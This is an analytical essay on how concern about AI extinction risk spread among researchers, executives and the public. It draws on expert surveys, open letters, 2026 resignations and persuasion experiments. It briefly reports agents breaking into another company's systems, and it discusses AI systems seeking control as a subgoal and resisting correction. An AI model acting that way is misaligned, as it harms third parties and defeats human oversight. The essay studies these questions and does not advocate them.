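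Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Turing and Good had worked. Governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration there. It acknowledged that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or a failure of control, but did not mention extinction.

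Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI's present harms, objected to warnings about runaway machines from people who had put billions of dollars into building them. Other critics suspected that companies wanted regulation that would suit them, or liked people thinking their products were dangerously powerful. These criticisms are a fair reason to discount an executive's signature, but they don't do much to explain why the professors signed, or why Hinton did after he had just quit his job at one of the companies.

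### Did researchers in general change their minds?

The views of famous signatories are weak evidence of what ordinary researchers think. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has four times surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, asking nearly the same questions each time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the third. AI Impacts published the fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports the fourth survey's figures alongside the earlier dates.

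The surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Round | Sampled from authors at | Replies (response rate) | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Median chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 5% ("extremely bad") |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 2059 | At least 5% |
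| 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5%, or 10% on one wording |
| 2024 | 6 venues | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 10% |

The last column combines answers to two different questions. In 2016 the surveyed researchers divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The later figures come from a more direct question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

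AI Impacts also kept its older question. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, and according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* it was still 5% in October 2023, after ChatGPT, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. The median for a very good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for a merely bad one rose from 10% to 15%. The expected date of HLMI was also about twelve years earlier in the 2023 round than in the 2022 round. So ChatGPT seems to have led the typical researcher to expect powerful AI sooner, but not to think it much more likely to end in disaster.

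If that is right, much of what happened in 2023 was researchers disclosing worries they already had. Many had given a 5% chance to something like extinction in a confidential survey, in the same year that Etzioni told the public few experts saw a threat. Some of this worry already existed in 2012 and 2013, when Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller carried out the survey that Dafoe and Russell later cited. But that was at least three years after the AAAI panel met, so the survey can't show whether researchers had become worried since then or had been worried all along. Kruel's hand-picked respondents in 2011 mostly gave far lower estimates.

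The 5% figure could be too high if people who fear AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had given the subject little or no thought.

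This last finding makes it unlikely that a few enthusiasts produced the result. But it also suggests that the answers may not reflect much thought, since people who can hardly remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as everyone else. A cautious person might say five per cent about any alarming possibility they couldn't rule out. Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates and thinks their main use is to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which they do well. Non-response remains a problem, since nine in ten of those invited in 2024 did not reply, and comparing their ages and countries with those of the respondents can't show what they think about extinction.

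The forecast dates are even less reliable. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for machines being able to do every task was 2042, but for every occupation it was 2098, even though the two questions are close to logically equivalent. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. That 44-year gap is larger than the shift in forecasts between the first round and the fourth, which spanned eight years of rapid progress.

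The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% in 2024, but a modest shift in opinion could have caused this because people answer such questions in round numbers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, the figure for all the wordings together was 51%. Respondents had probably become somewhat more pessimistic. The mean answer in 2024 was higher than the median, at about 18%, because a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

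Support for safety research rose earlier and more steadily. Just under half of the researchers surveyed in 2016 wanted society to give it more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68%, well before ChatGPT, and the share was 72% in the 2024 round. The 2021 question's definition of safety included making systems robust and trustworthy, so even someone who thought extinction absurd could have supported giving it more priority.

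A rival survey by a team at University College London questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers and found little concern, Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when asked an open-ended question. Grace objects that only 4% of the people invited took part and that the method of choosing them was not transparent. She has her own survey to defend, but her objections are sound. Both results can be true, because people can think a disaster is possible without naming it as a worry, as most do with house fires. Even in the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information and only 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

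### From Paris to September 2026

Official interest stopped growing after Bletchley. France named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. For a while, people who had warned of extinction in 2023 seemed out of fashion.

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky and Soares bypassed governments and took the argument to general readers. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, presents the early advocates' position in its most extreme form. Their case does not depend on a small probability of catastrophe, and Soares has since said that everyone dying is the most likely outcome.

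The next warnings came from employees of AI companies, who issued a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. According to the text reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. The letter argues that the world may need "the option to buy time" but has no tools for slowing all the leading developers at once. It doesn't mention extinction, and people with very different expectations could sign it.

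The September statements were blunter and came a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added that executives spoke carefully to the press but expressed fear in private.

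Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI systems follow human intentions, backed him up. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express reported in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that this was his personal view, not the company's, and that he rated the risk from today's models as low. He also wrote that researchers had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one.

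Others followed within days. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

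Few of these people were new to the concern. Hubinger had worked at MIRI, and Christiano had spent years on the problem, so their estimates don't show what the average engineer at either company believes. Such people had also given odds in public before. In 2023 Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25%, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had given a range of 10–90%, and Christiano had published detailed estimates. The difference by September 2026 was that more people outside the field took notice.

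### Ten per cent of what?

By the autumn of 2026 "10%" had become the figure that everybody quoted, and it stood for several different things.

The AI Impacts survey's figure is the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power, with no date attached. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the same result as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". This leaves out the second outcome and so misrepresents any respondent who pictured humanity alive but no longer in charge. Hubinger's figure was for everybody dying within ten years, but a summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", which had little more than three years left.

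Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, then said that someone else's estimate of a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports his remark alongside another 10% estimate, from a panel of more than 270 experts assembled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The panel was estimating the chance, over five years and without further safeguards, of a disaster that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

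*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and found that they also gave a figure of 10%. Since such models learn from text that includes the surveys and the interviews, this is better evidence of how widely the number has spread than of whether it is right. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of people's estimates. Someone who says 10% in 2026 has very likely heard the figure before, so matching estimates can't be counted as separate measurements.

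### What the public thinks

The general public is now at least as worried as the experts. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) notes that in the same poll 63% thought AI would probably escape human control, and 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them helpful. The poll took place almost a year before Coxon resigned, so his statement can't have caused these results.

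After September 2026, pollsters asked more about the pace of AI development. An Associated Press poll in October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. People in both parties shared the worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

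Many Russians are worried too. In an early November survey of 1,800 Russian adults, 59% leaned towards seeing fears of AI escaping human control as justified and 31% towards seeing them as exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians called the threat of losing control over AI real"). The over-60s were the most worried and the under-30s the least.

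Polls like these measure agreement with a sentence the pollster wrote. Many of the 53% may never have considered the matter before being asked, and when people volunteer a specific fear, it is often about work. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was self-driving trucks running up and down the highway all day and night. Still, a politician who repeats the early advocates' claim today will not sound strange to most voters, as one would have in 2009 or even in 2016.

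### Who still rejects the concern

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, remains the most eminent sceptic. He still argues that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get nearly everything they read through AI. On this view, the warnings are themselves dangerous, because rules written in fear of superintelligence could give a few large companies control of the technology.

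Other critics attack the quality of the argument. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that a scientific claim must be possible to prove false, and that predictions of extinction fail this test. Her objection is strong against a bare forecast such as "10% within a decade", because only the catastrophe itself could confirm it and ten years without one would be weak evidence against it. The objection is weaker against the steps of the argument, such as the claim that capable systems resist correction, because researchers can test those.

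Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objects to the usual account of how an AI would cause extinction, in which it designs a lethal virus. He says making such a virus is much harder than designing it on a computer, because each step of the assembly has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. If it were easy, he argues, drug design would be easy too. His argument makes one route to extinction less likely, but people who fear a superintelligence reply that it could trick humans into doing the laboratory work.

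Outright rejection now seems to be a minority position among researchers, though the latest evidence is thin. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the website Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn of AI's biggest risk") reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not plausible at all. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* ("Does AI threaten humanity?") adds that nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), probably describing the same survey, reported in November that more than half of the researchers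 questioned favoured slowing or stopping. The sample was very small, and the researchers answered a month after Coxon's resignation was widely reported.

More often, dissenters accept that the danger exists but rank it below others. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% said the main danger of the next ten years was people using AI maliciously, and 28.2% chose its effects on the economy and on who holds power. A share smaller than either group chose AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Nearly half of respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity on the whole.

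## What changed minds: argument, technical progress, status or money?

Between the AAAI panel of 2009 and the extinction statement of 2023, AI improved enormously, famous people took up the concern, and donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Any of these could explain why so many people changed their minds, as could the simplest explanation, that they heard a good argument and accepted it. Each explanation makes a different prediction about who should have changed their minds and when.

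### Argument: how Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

If argument was what changed people's minds, they should have changed soon after people heard the argument, or after somebody improved it, whatever AI could do at the time. The best-documented case is Holden Karnofsky, who declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes his move from sceptic to advocate. By then he was helping to run the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives a longer, step-by-step account of the change.

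Karnofsky first came across the idea in 2007 and accepted much of its logic. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible, and he saw no reason to assume it would be friendly. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, and he felt unqualified to judge the question himself. He assumed that an important subject would have experts somewhere, and that if they weren't worried, they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to explain. By 2012 his best guess was that the missing counterargument involved the difference between tools and agents.

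That was a reasonable way to defer to experts, and he could check whether the counterarguments existed. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that most of their colleagues had no interest in the subject, or avoided it for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. But it attracted a lot of favourable attention, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him. He saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools, and friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their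 colleagues. After reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, he concluded that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist, though he did not read the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom.

Karnofsky now explained the silence by saying that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The question mixes technical and social matters, has no direct bearing on any recognisable near-term problem, and belongs to no particular branch of computer science. He thought nobody clearly qualified as an expert, and he knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into the question than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He resolved to be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an argument.

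If AI researchers' dismissal counted for little in 2009 because they were not the relevant experts, their alarm in 2023 should count for less too. Someone who builds neural networks knows a great deal about how fast they are improving, but less about whether people could control a superintelligence. Karnofsky's check was also weaker than he made it sound, because an institute that already took the danger seriously organised the Puerto Rico conference, and a researcher who thought the subject silly had little reason to go.

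Other things influenced him too. Deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for results) suggested that an agent might be easier to build than a tool, and that people would struggle to see how either reached its decisions. MIRI had become better run. He had come to think more highly of effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, whose members had long worried about AI. He shared a house with a former member of Bostrom's institute, though he thought his social circle was a relatively minor factor.

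Karnofsky didn't think he had been unreasonable before. He wrote that he had understood the basic argument all along and that it took new observations to move him. Over eight years, he changed his mind about what the experts' silence meant. So even this conversion was not a response to a new argument, though it looks like a victory for argument.

### Technical progress: from blind robots to explained jokes

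If technical progress changed minds, people should have shifted in clusters after AI did something surprising, and those who understood the surprise best should have been among the first. Bart Selman, an AI researcher who co-chaired the 2009 panel, described such a shift in slides that seem to date from about 2014. He wrote that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

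The main reason was that machine perception had started to work, after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that the program would be given a description of its surroundings. But robots could not really see or hear. Even Stanley, a celebrated driverless car of 2005, drove around "blind", as Selman put it. Once a program could recognise what was in front of it, researchers could use decades of older work.

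Selman added that the field had not expected this. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had moved away from them. The networks had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He also credited commercial investment on a scale unprecedented in AI. A surprise like this makes human-level AI seem nearer, but also gives researchers reason to trust their forecasts less, including the forecast that there is plenty of time.

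Selman listed commonsense reasoning among the things machines still could not do. He borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni, in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" and the reader has to work out that "it" means the table. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton gave this kind of progress as a reason for changing his mind. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he told a conference that May that large language models were starting to do commonsense reasoning. He had also told The Spectator, in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, that PaLM, a Google model, shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny. Before that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat".

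He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. Now he thought they might be a better form of intelligence, for two reasons, according to Brown. The models had far fewer connections than a brain but seemed to hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Many copies of one model could also run on different machines and share whatever each one learned, whereas teaching another person quantum mechanics is long and painful. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

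The rest of Hinton's reasoning was old. He feared that systems able to set their own subgoals would quickly find that gaining control helped with almost any other goal, which is close to what Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008. A program that explains jokes convinced Hinton that machines might become more capable than people, and fairly soon. It was no evidence for the claim about control, but the early advocates' argument now applied to something he expected to exist.

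Yoshua Bengio's case is similar. He wrote in 2023 that he had been interested in the subject for about a decade, so he had already been exposed to the argument. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explained that his results had seemed so far from human abilities, and the work so academic, that for most of his career he hadn't considered how others might misuse it. ChatGPT changed that. He had a "visceral" reaction to it, according to TIME, and took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared the experience to thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. That is an unpleasant thing to believe about one's own career, which may help explain why he didn't believe it sooner.

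Technical progress cannot be the whole explanation, because Yann LeCun saw the same systems and was not alarmed. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, so he understood the technology as well as they did. Bengio asked in the same essay how rational colleagues with the same humanist values could disagree so strongly, and he called for more humility.

Surveys of AI researchers show the same limit. Respondents in 2023 expected human-level AI more than a decade sooner than respondents in 2022 did, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was no higher. Better chatbots are good evidence of when powerful machines will arrive, but much weaker evidence of how those machines will behave.

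### Status: who could afford to say it?

If status changed minds, people would speak up after someone eminent had done so, whether or not they had a new reason. Speaking early certainly had a downside. In the 2011 conversation with Karnofsky (GiveWell 2011), Jaan Tallinn said that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of AGI, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right". A serious researcher at a large company had endorsed the early advocates years before it was respectable, and hardly anyone noticed.

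The reception of *Superintelligence* is probably the best evidence that status mattered. If Karnofsky was right that its message closely resembled MIRI's, the main difference was that it now came from an Oxford professor, in a book published by a university press with Bill Gates's endorsement on the cover. But the book was also better written than most earlier work on the subject, and it appeared just as deep learning was taking off, so we can't know whether it would have sold as well in 2005.

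Famous endorsers might change what other people believe, or only what they are willing to admit. The confidential survey of 2016 suggests that many researchers were already somewhat worried before Hinton and Bengio spoke. But Grace (2017) reported that, of the 118 researchers who answered a question about this in the same survey, most thought people's concerns about future risks came largely from misunderstanding AI research. When 74 of them explained the misunderstandings, a common theme was that AI was much further from general ability than outsiders supposed.

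So a typical researcher could privately give disaster a 5% chance and still think that the people talking about it were confused. Grace suspected that researchers were partly misunderstanding those people. In her experience, AI researchers often take for granted that nobody should worry about a danger decades ahead, so they assume that anyone who is worried expects it soon. Researchers who thought this way but privately saw a risk had a good reason to keep quiet, since admitting to the worry would associate them with people they considered confused. Hinton's example let them voice it alongside a respected researcher instead. This explanation is plausible, but no survey asked the same researchers before and after 2023 whether they had been holding back.

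Status also can't explain how the process started. Hinton and Bengio were not following anyone more eminent in their field, and both gave technical reasons for changing their minds.

### Money and organisation

Early advocates and their successors spent years building a field around the concern. A student who read about AI risk on an online forum could get career advice from 80,000 Hours, a charity that steers people towards jobs it thinks especially useful. Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive gave the student a reason to hurry. Research papers turned a philosophical worry into problems that a programmer could work on, and prize competitions paid newcomers to try. A few years later the student might still read the forum while working at an AI company or advising a government.

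If money and organisation explain the change, concern should have risen after the grants did, and mostly among the people who received them. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues for this explanation in Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic*. Using public grant data, she estimates that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014, with the money coming mainly from Open Philanthropy. She adds that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, and that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the funds of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

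The spending continued. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that it has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. That is nearly 380 times the Singularity Institute's whole budget for 2009. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

Weiss-Blatt's chronology is more persuasive than her totals. She notes that when the public first tried ChatGPT and the new image generators in 2022, journalists wrote about copyright and students cheating. Extinction reached the headlines only in 2023, after a *New York Times* columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the two funded organisations published their letters. The new technology by itself had most people worrying about problems like cheating, and it took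 somebody with an argument ready, and staff to collect signatures, to turn their attention to extinction.

But her claim that a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" produced the concern goes too far. Karnofsky had decided by early 2015 that the risk was real, before Open Philanthropy supported the Future of Life Institute's research grants later that year. The collapse of a large donor also offers a rough test. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the field through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his company went bankrupt that November. Concern about extinction then spread faster than ever. This doesn't show that money was unimportant, because earlier grants had already trained people and founded organisations, but new funding evidently didn't trigger the spread.

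Money did not quickly bring the field academic respect either. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI systems, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion".

Money may have had more effect on the amount of independent evidence. Transformer describes a community in which funders and researchers work in the same few buildings, share houses and date one another. A paper it quotes warns that studies of deceptive AI could repeat the mistakes of researchers who, fifty years ago, persuaded themselves that apes had learned language. Its writers wanted better evidence because they thought the danger was serious. If a dozen groups share a funder and a circle of friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement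 among a dozen unconnected groups.

### Is it marketing, or a distraction?

Some critics think AI companies encourage fear of their own products. In this tactic, which Transformer calls safety-washing, a company's leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then say they must build it quickly because they will do so more responsibly than their rivals.

The concern started at a small charity fifteen years before OpenAI existed, which is good evidence against the claim that companies invented it to sell their products. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they spread it, because an executive can use a fear that others sincerely hold. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for talk about its downsides. That is odd behaviour for a firm that sells itself through fear, although a firm might like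 grand warnings about the future and still dislike papers on the faults of its current product.

Careers in AI make it harder to tell what changed people's minds. According to Clearer Thinking, Karnofsky now works at Anthropic on its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, so listeners may reasonably discount what he says about AI risk today. But his account of changing his mind dates from 2016, about five years before Anthropic was founded.

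A related charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, notes that some critics also say the distraction is deliberate. He cites two preliminary studies of whether attention to one subject reduces attention to the other. Grunewald looked at various measures of interest in AI ethics after the open letters of 2023 and found that attention and resources had risen substantially, though the letters may deserve little of the credit, because ChatGPT had made people more interested in everything to do with AI. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered the arguments about extinction gave more support to dealing with present harms.

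Häggström, who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, does not claim that either study is conclusive. But if anyone did try to distract the public from present harms, the early evidence suggests that they failed.

### What happens when people hear the argument?

Experiments can isolate the effect of argument better than history can, since the technology kept changing while people argued. The most ambitious was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 169 people, about half of them experts on various risks and the rest "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting events over a year or two. Over several months they made forecasts, exchanged reasons in teams and revised their numbers, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive explanations. By the end, the gap between AI experts and superforecasters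 had hardly narrowed, with the median AI expert putting the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3% and the median superforecaster at about 0.4%.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for events that would change each other's minds. At the end, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at around 20% and the sceptics put it at around 0.1%, close to where they began. By then they understood each other's arguments fairly well. They disagreed mainly about how quickly the world is likely to change and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs, and few events in the near future could settle those questions.

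Both projects involved small, unrepresentative groups, and the participants had good reason to defend views they had already put on record. The tournament also ended just before ChatGPT came out. Still, the participants were paid to listen to each other for weeks or months, and they barely changed their minds.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether one short reading could change minds. Field asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk, gave each of them one of four short readings at random, and asked again. One reading was by Stuart Russell, another was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI's near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern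 rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers found Russell's piece the most convincing.

This is weak evidence that argument fails to change minds. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so Field could have missed a modest effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also a poor substitute for reading a book.

Field also found that many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety, and this finding has had more influence on how people explain disagreement. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the term. Those who knew it less well were more likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

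The figures don't show that. The correlation was -0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried are more likely to learn the vocabulary, and Field had recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample from a fellowship on AI safety. These researchers knew the terms and were much more worried than anyone else, so they could have produced much of the correlation. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply.

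A less expert audience was easier to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising objections, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Of the about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

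Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose by only one broad band, from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

People who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the talk itself seems to have caused the difference.

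One of the two researchers was therefore measuring the effect of his own talk, and there was no comparison group that heard a sceptic or no talk at all. The attendees had chosen a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, and their initial median estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Some may have felt obliged to give a higher number after listening for an hour. Nobody asked them again a month later to see whether the change had lasted. Kestin and Soares treat the audience's growing confidence as a sign of real updating, but people also grow more confident after hearing a one-sided case, and most of this event was one man's argument and his answers to objections.

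But the Harvard result makes sense when taken with the tournament. An argument can sway people who have not yet formed a view much more than people who have. This would explain why the early advocates could recruit students through a blog, while established professors did not change their minds until they saw a machine do something they had thought was decades away.

### Does it help to keep saying the same thing?

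Social psychologists have studied how a minority without power can influence a majority. In the best-known experiment, from 1969, Serge Moscovici and his colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six people, two of them accomplices, and asked each person to name the colour aloud. When both accomplices called every slide green, the other participants said "green" about 8% of the time, and roughly a third of them said it at least once. When the accomplices said "green" for only two thirds of the slides, the 8% fell to about 1%.

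Moscovici thought that minorities persuade others by being consistent. People who disagree with everyone and never waver seem to have a reason, so others reconsider the question. In a follow-up test, participants sorted shades between blue and green, and those who had heard the consistent accomplices called more of them green. The effect appeared even among people who had gone on saying "blue" in front of the group. A minority might therefore change people's private views before it changes what they will say in public, as seems to have happened with some AI researchers before 2023.

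The comparison is limited. Moscovici's accomplices made up a third of the group, sat in the same room as equals, and disagreed about something that put nobody's career at risk. The early advocates were a tiny fraction of the people thinking about AI, and most of the profession never heard them. They also wavered, at least about what to do. Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence and later gave up the plan. They were consistent mainly in saying that the problem was important and that a machine would not be safe by default.

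Moscovici's accomplices called blue slides green every time, and they still persuaded some people. Persistence can help a minority get a hearing whether the minority is right or wrong.

### What the timing supports

Of the four explanations, argument alone fits the order of events worst. By 2010 anyone could read the main steps in a few short papers, but the profession's views didn't change. Technical progress fits the dates best. Selman, Hinton and Bengio all cited it, and both waves of change, around 2014 and in 2023, followed surprising results. But progress can't explain why people came to fear losing control of AI instead of simply being impressed by it. That fear also required the argument, which two decades of writing had made easy to find by 2023.

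Commercial interest came too late to have started the concern. Large grants also came after the first people had been persuaded, though they funded the organisations that were ready to respond with a letter when ChatGPT appeared.

Status is much harder to separate from technical progress, because the most prestigious researchers were also the ones who best understood what the new systems could do. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, other researchers heard that an eminent scientist was frightened, that the new systems had surprised him, and why he thought they might seek control. Any of these could have persuaded the people who signed the extinction statement later that month, and they might not have known which one did.

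## Was the minority right?

### Why nobody can score the main claim yet

The early advocates' main claim was that AI catastrophe is a serious possibility, and some of them thought it likely. Nobody can judge today whether they were right, because the machines they feared do not exist yet and a single outcome can't settle a probability anyway. If a weather forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and the day stays dry, the true chance could have been 1% or 30%. But she makes hundreds of forecasts, so anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days to which she gave 10%. Forecasts about the first superintelligence can't be checked this way, because there will be only one.

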